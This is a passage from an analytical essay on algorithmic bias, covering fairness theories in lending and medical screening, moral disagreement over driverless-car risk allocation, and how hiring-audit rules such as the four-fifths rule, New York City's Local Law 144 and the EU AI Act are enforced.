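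Loi and colleagues think zip codes fail the test as evidence of creditworthiness because they are informative mainly as a sign of unequal access to wealth. Income seems to pass, since a person with little money would struggle to repay a large loan even in a just society. Their medical examples suggest the same distinction. If a drug works less well in people with diabetes, a hospital may take diabetes into account when the drug is scarce, even if injustice has made the disease more common in one group. But if poor patients benefit less only because they cannot get to follow-up appointments, the hospital should arrange transport instead of denying them the drug.

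If that is right, the bank could drop zip codes and still refuse many members of B because of low incomes that discrimination caused. The test covers only evidence that works because society is unjust, not all evidence of hardship that injustice produced. It also requires people to imagine a society without the injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, which seems achievable for cameras and zip codes. It is much harder to judge how well a credit record would predict repayment in such a society.

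### Whether a charge of bias must convince everyone

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* opposes putting any of these theories into an official standard while reasonable people reject them. It argues that people who allege bias in a policy debate are demanding that someone fix the algorithm, restrict it or compensate people. Such a demand, it argues, is permissible only if nobody could reasonably disagree that the person ought to comply. Otherwise, the speaker is imposing their will on a moral equal.

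Barrett and Schmidt's *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* gives the more familiar form of this principle, which limits what the state may do. The *Bioethics* paper extends it to ethics committees, policy guidelines, activism, social media pile-ons, and even someone who corners a technology executive in a restaurant to complain about bias. The extended principle does not cover a philosophy seminar, or an executive who decides that the company's own algorithm is too biased to use.

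The requirement does not rule out a demand merely because some people oppose it. The paper counts disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. The paper argues that some vaccine mandates would pass, because even a libertarian should accept limits on exposing other people to serious danger.

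The paper objects to two assumptions behind many charges of bias. One is the egalitarian assumption that inequality is bad in itself. Reasonable people can doubt this, because it implies there is something good about making better-off people worse off even when nobody gains. The other is that contributing to an unjust situation is always wrong. The singer Taylor Swift benefits from prejudices about race, sexuality and appearance, and each ticket she sells adds to the resulting inequality, but selling tickets does not seem wrong. The same is true of a homeowner who sells before other people's racism lowers the price of the house.

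### The eye-disease example

The paper's main example is a program that screens people with diabetes for serious damage to the retina. Trained human graders detect 90% of cases among people who attend screening. The program detects 97% of cases in an ethnic group called M and 100% in everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients with this damage in each group, the graders would miss 100 per group. The program would miss 30 in M and none outside it, so it misses fewer cases in both groups but creates a gap between them.

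In a variant, the program detects only 89% of cases in M but still 100% in everyone else. It misses 110 patients in M, ten more than the human graders do. The table shows what theories of justice imply about using each version for all patients.

| Theory | Main idea | 97% detected in M | 89% detected in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarianism | Inequality is always wrong overall | Wrong to use | Wrong to use |
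| Moderate egalitarianism | Inequality is always wrong in one respect | Wrong in one respect, perhaps acceptable overall | Wrong in at least one respect |
| Prioritarianism | Benefits matter more for worse-off people | Perhaps justified, with a duty to keep improving it | Unjust |
| Sufficientarianism | Everyone should have enough | No injustice | Unjust, because care falls below the accepted standard |
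| Classical liberalism | People need freedom and a basic safety net | No injustice | Unjust, because care falls below a decent minimum |
| Libertarianism | Force, theft and deception are wrong | No injustice | Unjust, because patients expect the accepted standard |
| Utilitarianism | Total well-being should be as high as possible | No objection to the inequality itself | Wrong, because using it only outside M would be better |

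The paper concludes that people should not call the 97% version biased in a policy setting, because it is acceptable under at least one reasonable theory. They may call the 89% version biased, because using it for everyone is objectionable under all the theories.

In a further variant, members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of those whom graders refer to a specialist. Discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work, so they cannot afford time off for screening, and poor schooling has left them less aware of why it matters. The program that detects 97% of cases in M would give them more referrals but a smaller share of the total. For every 1,000 referrals that human graders would make, 73 go to members of M and 927 to other people. The program would raise these figures to about 79 and 1,030, reducing M's share to 7.1%.

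So an unjust disparity has grown. According to the paper, it is still reasonable to deny that the clinic does anything wrong, because fixing job discrimination is not the task of a diagnostic tool and may not be the clinic's responsibility. That seems right about the choice between this program and the graders, since going back to the graders would leave more members of M undiagnosed, but it does not excuse the health service from offering evening appointments.

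### Letting the most permissive theory decide

The paper ends with a definition of bias for public use. An algorithm is biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group, if using it violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and if nobody could reasonably deny that the violation involves its users shirking their responsibilities. The paper openly states that the most permissive reasonable theory decides whether a use counts as unjust.

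According to the paper, this does not make the definition ineffective. Libertarians are not always the most permissive, since they object to any inequality in how a government distributes money it raised through taxes. Many also accept that past seizures of property can make present inequalities unjust. The paper argues that it is unreasonable to think a bank does nothing wrong if it rejects Black applicants and accepts white ones with the same risk, because such discrimination harms or disrespects people. Libertarians who think the law should not punish discrimination can still call it biased, since criticism is not legal coercion.

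These replies account for the obvious cases, but they make the definition depend heavily on which theories count as reasonable. The paper excludes some libertarians partly because they cannot explain why harm and disrespect would be acceptable. An egalitarian could try to exclude the remaining libertarians by arguing that they cannot explain why people should bear the costs of injustices done to their parents. The paper accepts that its definition would become more egalitarian if such an argument succeeded.

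The libertarian objection to the 89% program is also weak. It depends on patients expecting the usual standard of care, so a clinic could avoid deceiving them by posting a notice that the program is less accurate for members of M. The paper could argue instead that every reasonable view recognizes a doctor's duty not to give patients negligent care, which is a better argument. But this is a professional duty, and banks have no equally settled duty to applicants, so the definition gives clearer answers in medicine than in lending.

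The definition probably rules out a charge of bias against the bank. The paper measures accuracy by how far predictions are from the truth. If default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the loan model's scores are off by 0.24 on average in A and 0.36 in B, so the model is less accurate for B. A libertarian might agree that the wealth gap is unjust if it resulted from theft or force. But people can reasonably deny that a bank shirks its responsibilities when it declines to lend to someone who will probably default.

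### Whether the requirement passes its own test

Telling activists and officials not to call an algorithm biased is also a moral demand. Many people would reject it, including those who think victims of injustice may complain without first finding an argument that libertarians accept. If their disagreement is reasonable, the requirement forbids imposing this demand on them.

A defender could say that a scholarly paper only explores the idea and imposes nothing. That would protect the paper but not an ethics committee that adopted its definition as policy. The defender could also use the strict account of reasonable disagreement to reply that critics of the requirement must have made some mistake. But egalitarians can say the same about libertarians, so the defender would need to show that disagreement about equality persists even when everyone reasons flawlessly, while disagreement about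 public justification does not. The paper's argument that unjustified demands are authoritarian gives the requirement some support, but it does not seem strong enough to show that every opponent is mistaken.

The requirement also favors the bank, because it shields the bank from a demand it could reasonably reject but gives applicants no similar protection against a lending policy they could reasonably reject. Refusing a loan demands nothing of the applicant, as a defender of the requirement can point out, but a refusal may affect the applicant's life far more than an accusation of bias affects the bank.

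The requirement is more persuasive as a limit on legal penalties than on criticism. A regulator who fines a bank should have reasons that do not depend on one contested theory of equality. A tenants' group that calls the same bank biased has much less power, and other people may learn about the injustice from its complaint.

Even under the paper's definition, a lender's own history can count against it. If the bank refused to lend in B's neighbourhoods for decades, and its model now marks applicants down because their families own no property, it would be hard to deny that the bank has some responsibility for their position. A bank that opened last year could use the same model on the same applicants without that responsibility.

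## Driverless cars and disagreement between cultures

A driverless car sometimes has to divide risk between its passengers and everyone else. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* discusses a car that puts its passengers first. This car is biased only if every life should count equally. Suppose most people in one country accept passenger priority and most people in another reject it. If public acceptance sets the standard, the car is biased in the second country but not in the first. But most people in one of the countries are mistaken if the standard is the same everywhere.

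### Putting passengers first

Danks and London suggest that passenger priority might be the only way to win people's trust. For example, suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads with human drivers. If everyone used impartial cars, 200 would die, and if everyone used cars that favour passengers, 250 would. But suppose only 20% of traffic would switch to impartial cars, while 60% would switch to cars that favour passengers. If deaths fall in proportion to the traffic that switches, 840 people would die with impartial cars on sale and 550 with cars that favour passengers.

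If cheaper insurance could persuade 57% of drivers to choose impartial cars, deaths would fall to 544 and the case for favouring passengers would fail. People's attitudes also matter to this argument only because they affect what people will buy, so it does not support the idea that their approval makes passenger priority right.

Manufacturers have reasons to favour passengers, who are their customers. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *An examination of discrimination and safety and liability risks*, also describe how a company could keep its liability costs level by making cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. If a manufacturer claims that the public will not trust impartial cars, that claim therefore needs independent evidence.

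The evidence on public attitudes does not show a clear split between cultures. In the Moral Machine study, a worldwide online survey about unavoidable crashes, people slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, and this preference was about equally strong in every part of the world. Attitudes do change with perspective. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies with more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. Participants who took the perspective of either the passenger or the pedestrian became more willing to sacrifice the other. The same person might therefore accept passenger priority when buying a car and reject it when walking home, which makes it hard to say what that person's society accepts.

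### Which pedestrians the software misses

A driverless car can only protect the people it detects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The first version of the paper reported that the detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones. King's College London publicized this gap in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). Nearly all of the gap came from two detectors, which missed dark-skinned pedestrians about 30 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. The average gap across the other six was 0.2 points. A revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, puts the average gap for all eight at 0.44 points.

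In the revised version, the detectors still missed more children (43.9%) than adults (23.8%), probably in part because children take up less of the image. The overall gap between men and women was only 1.2 percentage points. In the first version's figures, that gap appeared only at night, when the detectors missed 40% of women and 37% of men.

Tests of newer detectors give less cause for concern about demographic bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found no significant bias by gender, ethnicity or skin tone in a detector called YOLO11, although the researchers wanted it for labelling pictures, not for driving. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), by Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, tested eight detectors, some of them newer, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, and compared postures instead of demographic groups. The detectors did worse with people who had their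 legs together or their arms straight, and with people viewed from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually appears from a car. At the strictest confidence setting, one detector missed 61% of pedestrians and another, Cascade R-CNN, missed 11%. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest gaps between postures, so a company could choose it without sacrificing accuracy for equality.

All these tests use camera images and publicly available software. Jie Zhang, who worked on the 2023 study, argued in the press release that commercial cars probably have the same biases because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. This may be true, but manufacturers do not publish the details, and a car's laser sensors may detect a child that its camera missed.

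Cultural disagreement about whether to prioritise children hardly affects the judgement of a car that fails to detect them more often than adults. The car is biased if people of all ages should get equal protection, and more biased if children should come first. People who hold either view can demand a better detector.

### Learning from human drivers

Some researchers want general-purpose AI models to make driving decisions, and these models may pick up drivers' prejudices. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that Black pedestrians in the United States wait 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. They took 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, added a personal detail such as sex or disability, and asked language models whether the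 car should stop.

The model Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of scenes when the description left out the pedestrian's sex, but in 61% when the pedestrian was female. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians labelled "paralysed". GPT-4o almost always stopped, and its differences between groups were small. In a separate test with photographs, Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as fair-skinned and none of those it classified as dark-skinned, while Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women than for men. The photographs differed in other ways, so this test is weaker evidence that the personal trait caused the difference. Most of the models were small enough to run inside a car, and much stronger ones now exist.

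A model that copied American drivers exactly would follow American custom, but few people would call it unbiased for that reason. There is more reason to follow a custom when other people rely on it. A car trained in Pittsburgh is right to let the first left-turning driver go ahead there, because other drivers expect it. This reason does not apply to the habit of keeping Black pedestrians waiting, since nobody relies on it when planning a journey.

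### The Moral Machine study

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest body of evidence on cultural differences, collected through a website. Visitors saw a driverless car about to crash and chose which of two groups should die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were inside the car. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices.

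People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. Since one group always died, this means people spared the young roughly three times out of four. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* ranks the nine preferences by strength and places the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers eighth.

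Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and countries with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and people in the Southern cluster had an unusually strong preference for sparing women. The clusters differ mostly in how strongly people hold the preferences they share.

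A later study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), found a similar mixture of agreement and variation in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about killing one person to save several. The overall pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but its strength varied considerably.

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they are not representative samples of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues suggest that they resemble the internet-connected people most likely to buy driverless cars early. The results are therefore more useful for predicting early sales than for learning what a whole society would accept, since many of the people at risk from these cars will never buy one.

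### Adding the option of equal treatment

The Moral Machine did not let visitors say that a car should ignore age or sex. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when they offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a strong average preference for the young is compatible with a majority who want age to play no part. Suppose 49% of visitors always spare the young and the other 51% ignore age, and so spare the young half the time. The young then survive in 49 + 25.5 = 74.5% of choices and the old in 25.5%, which is the gap of 0.49 that Awad and colleagues found.

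But offering the option of equal treatment may also affect people's answers. A person can sincerely support a general rule against considering age and still choose to save the child when shown a picture of a child and an old man. It is unclear which answer is closer to what that person would believe after careful thought.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey, in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. Someone who holds that view may have no opinion about the relative value of the people ahead.

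### The German rules

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published rules in 2017 that do not follow the Moral Machine's majorities. According to Awad and colleagues, the rules put human life above animal life and forbid cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. They leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. They also prohibit those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people.

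The ban on weighing personal features resembles the rights-based ban on discrimination and does not depend on public approval. Awad and colleagues warn that governments adopting it will face a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult, but do not think governments have to follow public opinion. Bigman and Gray's finding suggests that the ban may be more popular than the Moral Machine's figures imply.

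The rule about uninvolved people seems to limit how far a car may favour its passengers. A car that swerves onto the pavement to save them endangers someone who had no part in creating the risk. Someone crossing against a red light is a harder case, because they helped create the danger. A car that followed the German rules would therefore need some way to judge who is responsible for a risk, though it could ignore people's age and wealth.

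### Dividing risk by formula

In everyday traffic, a car rarely has to choose who dies. Lim and Taeihagh give the more ordinary example of deciding how much room to leave a cyclist. The car can estimate each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do, then use a formula to choose between manoeuvres. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Munich proposed planning software that combines several aims, including low total risk, equal treatment and priority for whoever is worst off.

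In the invented example below, a car overtakes a cyclist on a road with oncoming lorries. Giving the cyclist more room puts the car's passenger in more danger. The risks are in deaths per ten million such manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Larger of the two risks | Total with the passenger counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
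| Leave moderate room | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Leave plenty of room | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A car that minimizes total deaths leaves the cyclist plenty of room. A car that protects whoever faces the greater risk leaves moderate room. This adds one death per ten million manoeuvres but spares the passenger a risk of 4. A car that counts its passenger twice passes close to the cyclist. So engineers who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about which car is biased.

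The same formula can also produce different driving on different roads. If fewer lorries cut the passenger's risks to a quarter of their size, the car would leave plenty of room under all three formulas. A visitor who saw cars pass close to cyclists in one country and leave them more room in another could easily mistake a difference in traffic for a difference in values.

None of these formulas uses the cyclist's age. But age would matter if they included how badly each person would be hurt, because an old cyclist is more likely than a young one to die in the same collision. A car programmed to minimize deaths would then leave more room for old cyclists. That arguably breaks a ban on weighing personal features, although the car would be using age to predict harm, not to rank the value of lives. The ban would have to be worded to distinguish between those two uses to allow extra care around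 frail people.

### Whether people want different measures for different decisions

People's judgements might also settle the wider dispute over fairness measures if people consistently wanted one measure for courts and another for banks. Starke, Baleis and colleagues reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) and concluded that preferences depend heavily on context. The table gives some of the results they report.

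| Decision | Options | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crime and skin cancer | Several measures that compare groups | Equal selection rates, for both predictions |
| Criminal justice | Equal false positive rates, accuracy or outcomes | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy |
| Dividing money between loan applicants | Equal shares, everything to the likeliest to repay, or shares in proportion to repayment rates | Proportional shares |
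| Allocating coursework topics to students | Five ideas of fairness | No agreement |

These results are weaker evidence for context-dependence than they first appear. The loan studies asked people how to divide money, while the criminal justice study asked them which statistics to equalize, so the answers may differ because the options did. The study of crime and skin cancer gave people the same options for two very different decisions, and the same measure did best in both. It did find that people cared more about accuracy and less about inequality when the stakes were high, but another study found that people ranked ethical considerations above accuracy.

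Preferences also depended on what people knew. People generally disliked the use of race or sex in deciding whom to hold before trial, but many more supported it after learning that it could improve outcomes for minorities. In another study, people who understood the mathematical definition of a fairness measure were more likely to reject it. A survey of people who lack this knowledge may record a misunderstanding rather than a standard they would defend.

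The review also provides little evidence about culture, because 23 of its 39 studies collected their data in the United States, and only one was done in China and one in South Korea.

### From disagreement to relativism

*The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler, 2021) discusses a version of moral relativism in which a society's own moral beliefs determine what is right there. A car that followed this view would change its settings at borders. If it drove from Russia, in the Moral Machine's Western cluster, into China, in the Eastern cluster, it would start giving less weight to saving a child.

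The main argument for relativism is that whole societies disagree about morality, and that it seems implausible that so many people are wrong. Pölzler points out that this argument works only if the disagreements are moral ones and do not come from different beliefs about the facts. Relativists also have to rule out that some societies are mistaken because of partiality or bad reasoning. Finally, they have to explain why the disagreement supports relativism and not nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths.

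Some of the variation between countries in the Moral Machine study probably reflects differences in local facts. Awad and colleagues found that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and suggest that people there are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. Where many crossings have broken signals, crossing against the light may not be reckless. People in richer and poorer countries could agree that those who take needless risks should bear more of the danger, and disagree only about which pedestrians are taking needless risks.

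Partiality may explain other differences. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for saving high-status people. Awad and colleagues suggest that daily experience of inequality may affect people's moral preferences. If that is right, the preference is poor evidence that high-status people's lives matter more in unequal countries. Most moral theories don't support it either. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, which compares the choices of 51,122 respondents with several ethical theories, left out status, sex and fitness because none of those theories treats people differently on those grounds.

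Better surveys could separate these explanations. Researchers could show the same crash to representative samples in several countries, and tell everyone whether the signal worked and how often local pedestrians obey it. If the countries' answers then converged, the original disagreement was about facts. Researchers could also give half of each sample the options of treating everyone equally and braking in lane. If the gap between countries shrank only in that half, the forced choice had caused part of it. If a gap remained after both changes, and after people had considered the crash as passenger and as pedestrian, it would be good evidence of a real moral difference.

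Even if societies really do differ morally, it does not follow that each is right about how cars should behave on its own roads. If most people in a country wanted cars to save white people first, simple relativism would require manufacturers to build such cars. Pölzler takes this objection seriously and prefers a qualified version, in which local beliefs determine what is right only within limits set by human nature and the human condition. Those limits are a fixed standard, so the remaining disagreement is about how much they cover. Even within them, relativists would have to say whether "society" means a region like the Eastern cluster, a country or somewhere as small as Bavaria, since the car's settings could differ with each choice.

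Pölzler's practical arguments for the relativistic car do not depend on relativism being true. The first is that people may adopt driverless cars sooner if the cars are programmed to reflect their values, which would save lives. The second is that the few countries that make most of the cars should not impose their moral views on everyone else. Someone who believes in fixed moral standards can accept both arguments. A country's citizens may have the right to decide how cars divide risk on their roads, just as they have the right to set speed limits, even if they choose badly.

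## Whether context-dependent standards can be checked and enforced

If the right standard depends on what a system is for, someone has to choose it, and that person often works for the company that built the system. A company that chooses after seeing its results can pick a measure it passes. It can also choose which groups to compare, which applicants to count and which cut-off to use. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions the term "discrimination-hacking" for this, by analogy with scientists who analyse their data in many ways and report only the analysis that worked.

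This objection is about enforcement, so it could be correct even if fairness requires different things of banks and courts. The obvious remedy is a single numerical standard for everyone.

### The four-fifths rule

American agencies have used a numerical threshold since 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's software advances 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8, so the employer just meets the rule. If the software advances 39 women, the ratio is 0.78 and the employer doesn't meet it.

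One applicant makes little statistical difference and should not matter that much. The gap between 50% and 39% is about 1.6 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that statisticians usually require before ruling out chance. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same rates, it would be almost five standard errors.

The ratio also depends on comparing acceptance rates instead of rejection rates. An employer whose software advances 95% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.84 and meets the rule, although it rejects women four times as often as men. Employers can therefore improve their ratio by having the software pass nearly everyone and leaving most of the selection to a later interview.

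A practice with a low ratio can still be legal, because the employer can defend it as related to the job and necessary for the business. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. A strength test might be lawful for firefighters and unlawful for accountants, even with the same ratio. The fixed number identifies practices that need a closer look, but deciding whether they are acceptable requires a judgment about the particular job.

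### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

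*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment, overrule it or count for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Because two employers can use identical software and only one may have to publish an audit, a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law.

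In the audits from that study, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The published results look this good partly because employers with bad results have reason not to publish them. Fines for failing to publish come to at most about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review by the New York State Comptroller, which called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department.

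Even employers that follow the law can publish misleading figures. Some of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected used "test data" from a random number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats real applicants. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Auditors must calculate impact ratios by dividing by the highest selection rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did.

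Missing information was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose an employer's software selects 50% of men and 80 of the 200 applicants known to be women, or 40%, for a ratio of 0.8. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the rate for women would be 80 ÷ 300 = 27% and the ratio 0.53. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60%, higher than the rate for men. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds like these and found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

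For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often use a much higher cut-off. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43.

The results of a hiring audit can depend heavily on which applicants the auditor counts together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a hiring tool in use, examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics using applicants' performance in online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. Under the federal guidelines, however, each job is assessed separately. By that method,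 the study found statistically significant ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. Combining jobs can hide such gaps. For example, if a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal.

Checking one employer at a time can still miss the harm of repeated rejection. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. One would expect this if many employers shared a tool that had misjudged someone like the creditworthy Jamila.

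New York applies the same formula to every employer, so none of these problems came from letting the standard vary with the setting. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can also decide whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process. A company can use any of these choices to seek a favorable result.

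### A fixed number can lose its legal force

A rule that is the same for every employer can still change with the government. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The Justice Department said the Guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. On this view, an employer with a ratio of 0.75 may start choosing people by race to reach 0.8. Former agency leaders reply, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC rescinds 40-year-old guidance*, that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. Under the opinion, selection procedures would also be presumed to be related to the job, which would weaken the contextual part of the test as well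 as the 0.8 threshold.

The Education Department and the FTC also gave up disparate-impact enforcement that summer, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still face disparate-impact lawsuits because the liability does not depend on the Guidelines.

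In December 2026 the EEOC also voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). New York City's law takes its list of groups from those reports, so the city may have to write its own list.

### European law and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, ties its requirements to what a system is for. Developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where people will use the system. A company that trained a CV screener on applications to German banks and sold it to Portuguese hospitals would have to show that its data suited the hospitals.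 Developers must also document how well a system performs for its intended groups, but, as Barr and colleagues point out, the Act defines neither bias nor fairness.

Since the developer declares the intended purpose, it can reduce its duties by declaring a narrow one. But customers and regulators can then see which uses the developer has not tested. Nobody knows yet how well this works in practice. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, also without a numerical threshold. Legislators later postponed its start date from February to June 2026.

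In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that European equality law is contextual by design. The European Court of Justice has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and whether the defendant's justification is good enough, and they often rely on common sense instead of statistics. Developers therefore cannot write a program to certify that a system complies.

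Wachter and colleagues still want judges to see consistent figures, and propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, within categories that matter to the decision. In the loan example, members of B make up 75% of the applicants refused and 33% of those accepted. Among applicants with the same risk score, the bank treats everyone alike, so the disparity disappears. A judge would have to decide whether the risk score is a legitimate reason to separate applicants. The bank cannot settle that question itself, and it may not learn the answer until someone sues. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred.

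Technical standards apply earlier, while the developer is still making choices. *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018) describes a draft standard that the engineering association IEEE has since published. Under the draft, bias is "unjustified" if the developer gives no operational reason for the criteria behind it, and "inappropriate" if it is legally or morally unacceptable in the social context where people use the system. Developers record their criteria, their reasons and the limits within which they have tested the system. An auditor can easily check that this record exists and predates the tests, but it is harder to check whether the reasons are good and whose social context counts. Of the 39 members of the drafting group who gave their location, 26 were in North America or Western Europe.

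A 2022 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC uses "bias" neutrally, to mean any systematic difference in treatment. According to Barr and colleagues, the report describes fair treatment as respecting established facts, beliefs and norms and not resulting from favouritism or unjust discrimination. A lender that refused loans to a minority out of custom would be respecting an established norm, so an auditor applying this definition could fault the lender only after deciding that the refusal was unjust.

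### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam's welfare department chose a standard for one decision, tested a system against that standard and stopped when the results were bad. Its caseworkers decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting applications to investigate, to find more errors while investigating fewer people. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

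Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first model by four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
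| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the last measure reflected efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. A city looking for a convenient result could have chosen that measure and reported that the model was more reliable for foreigners than for Dutch citizens.

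Even so, the city's measure could hide a disparity. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have passed, but it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

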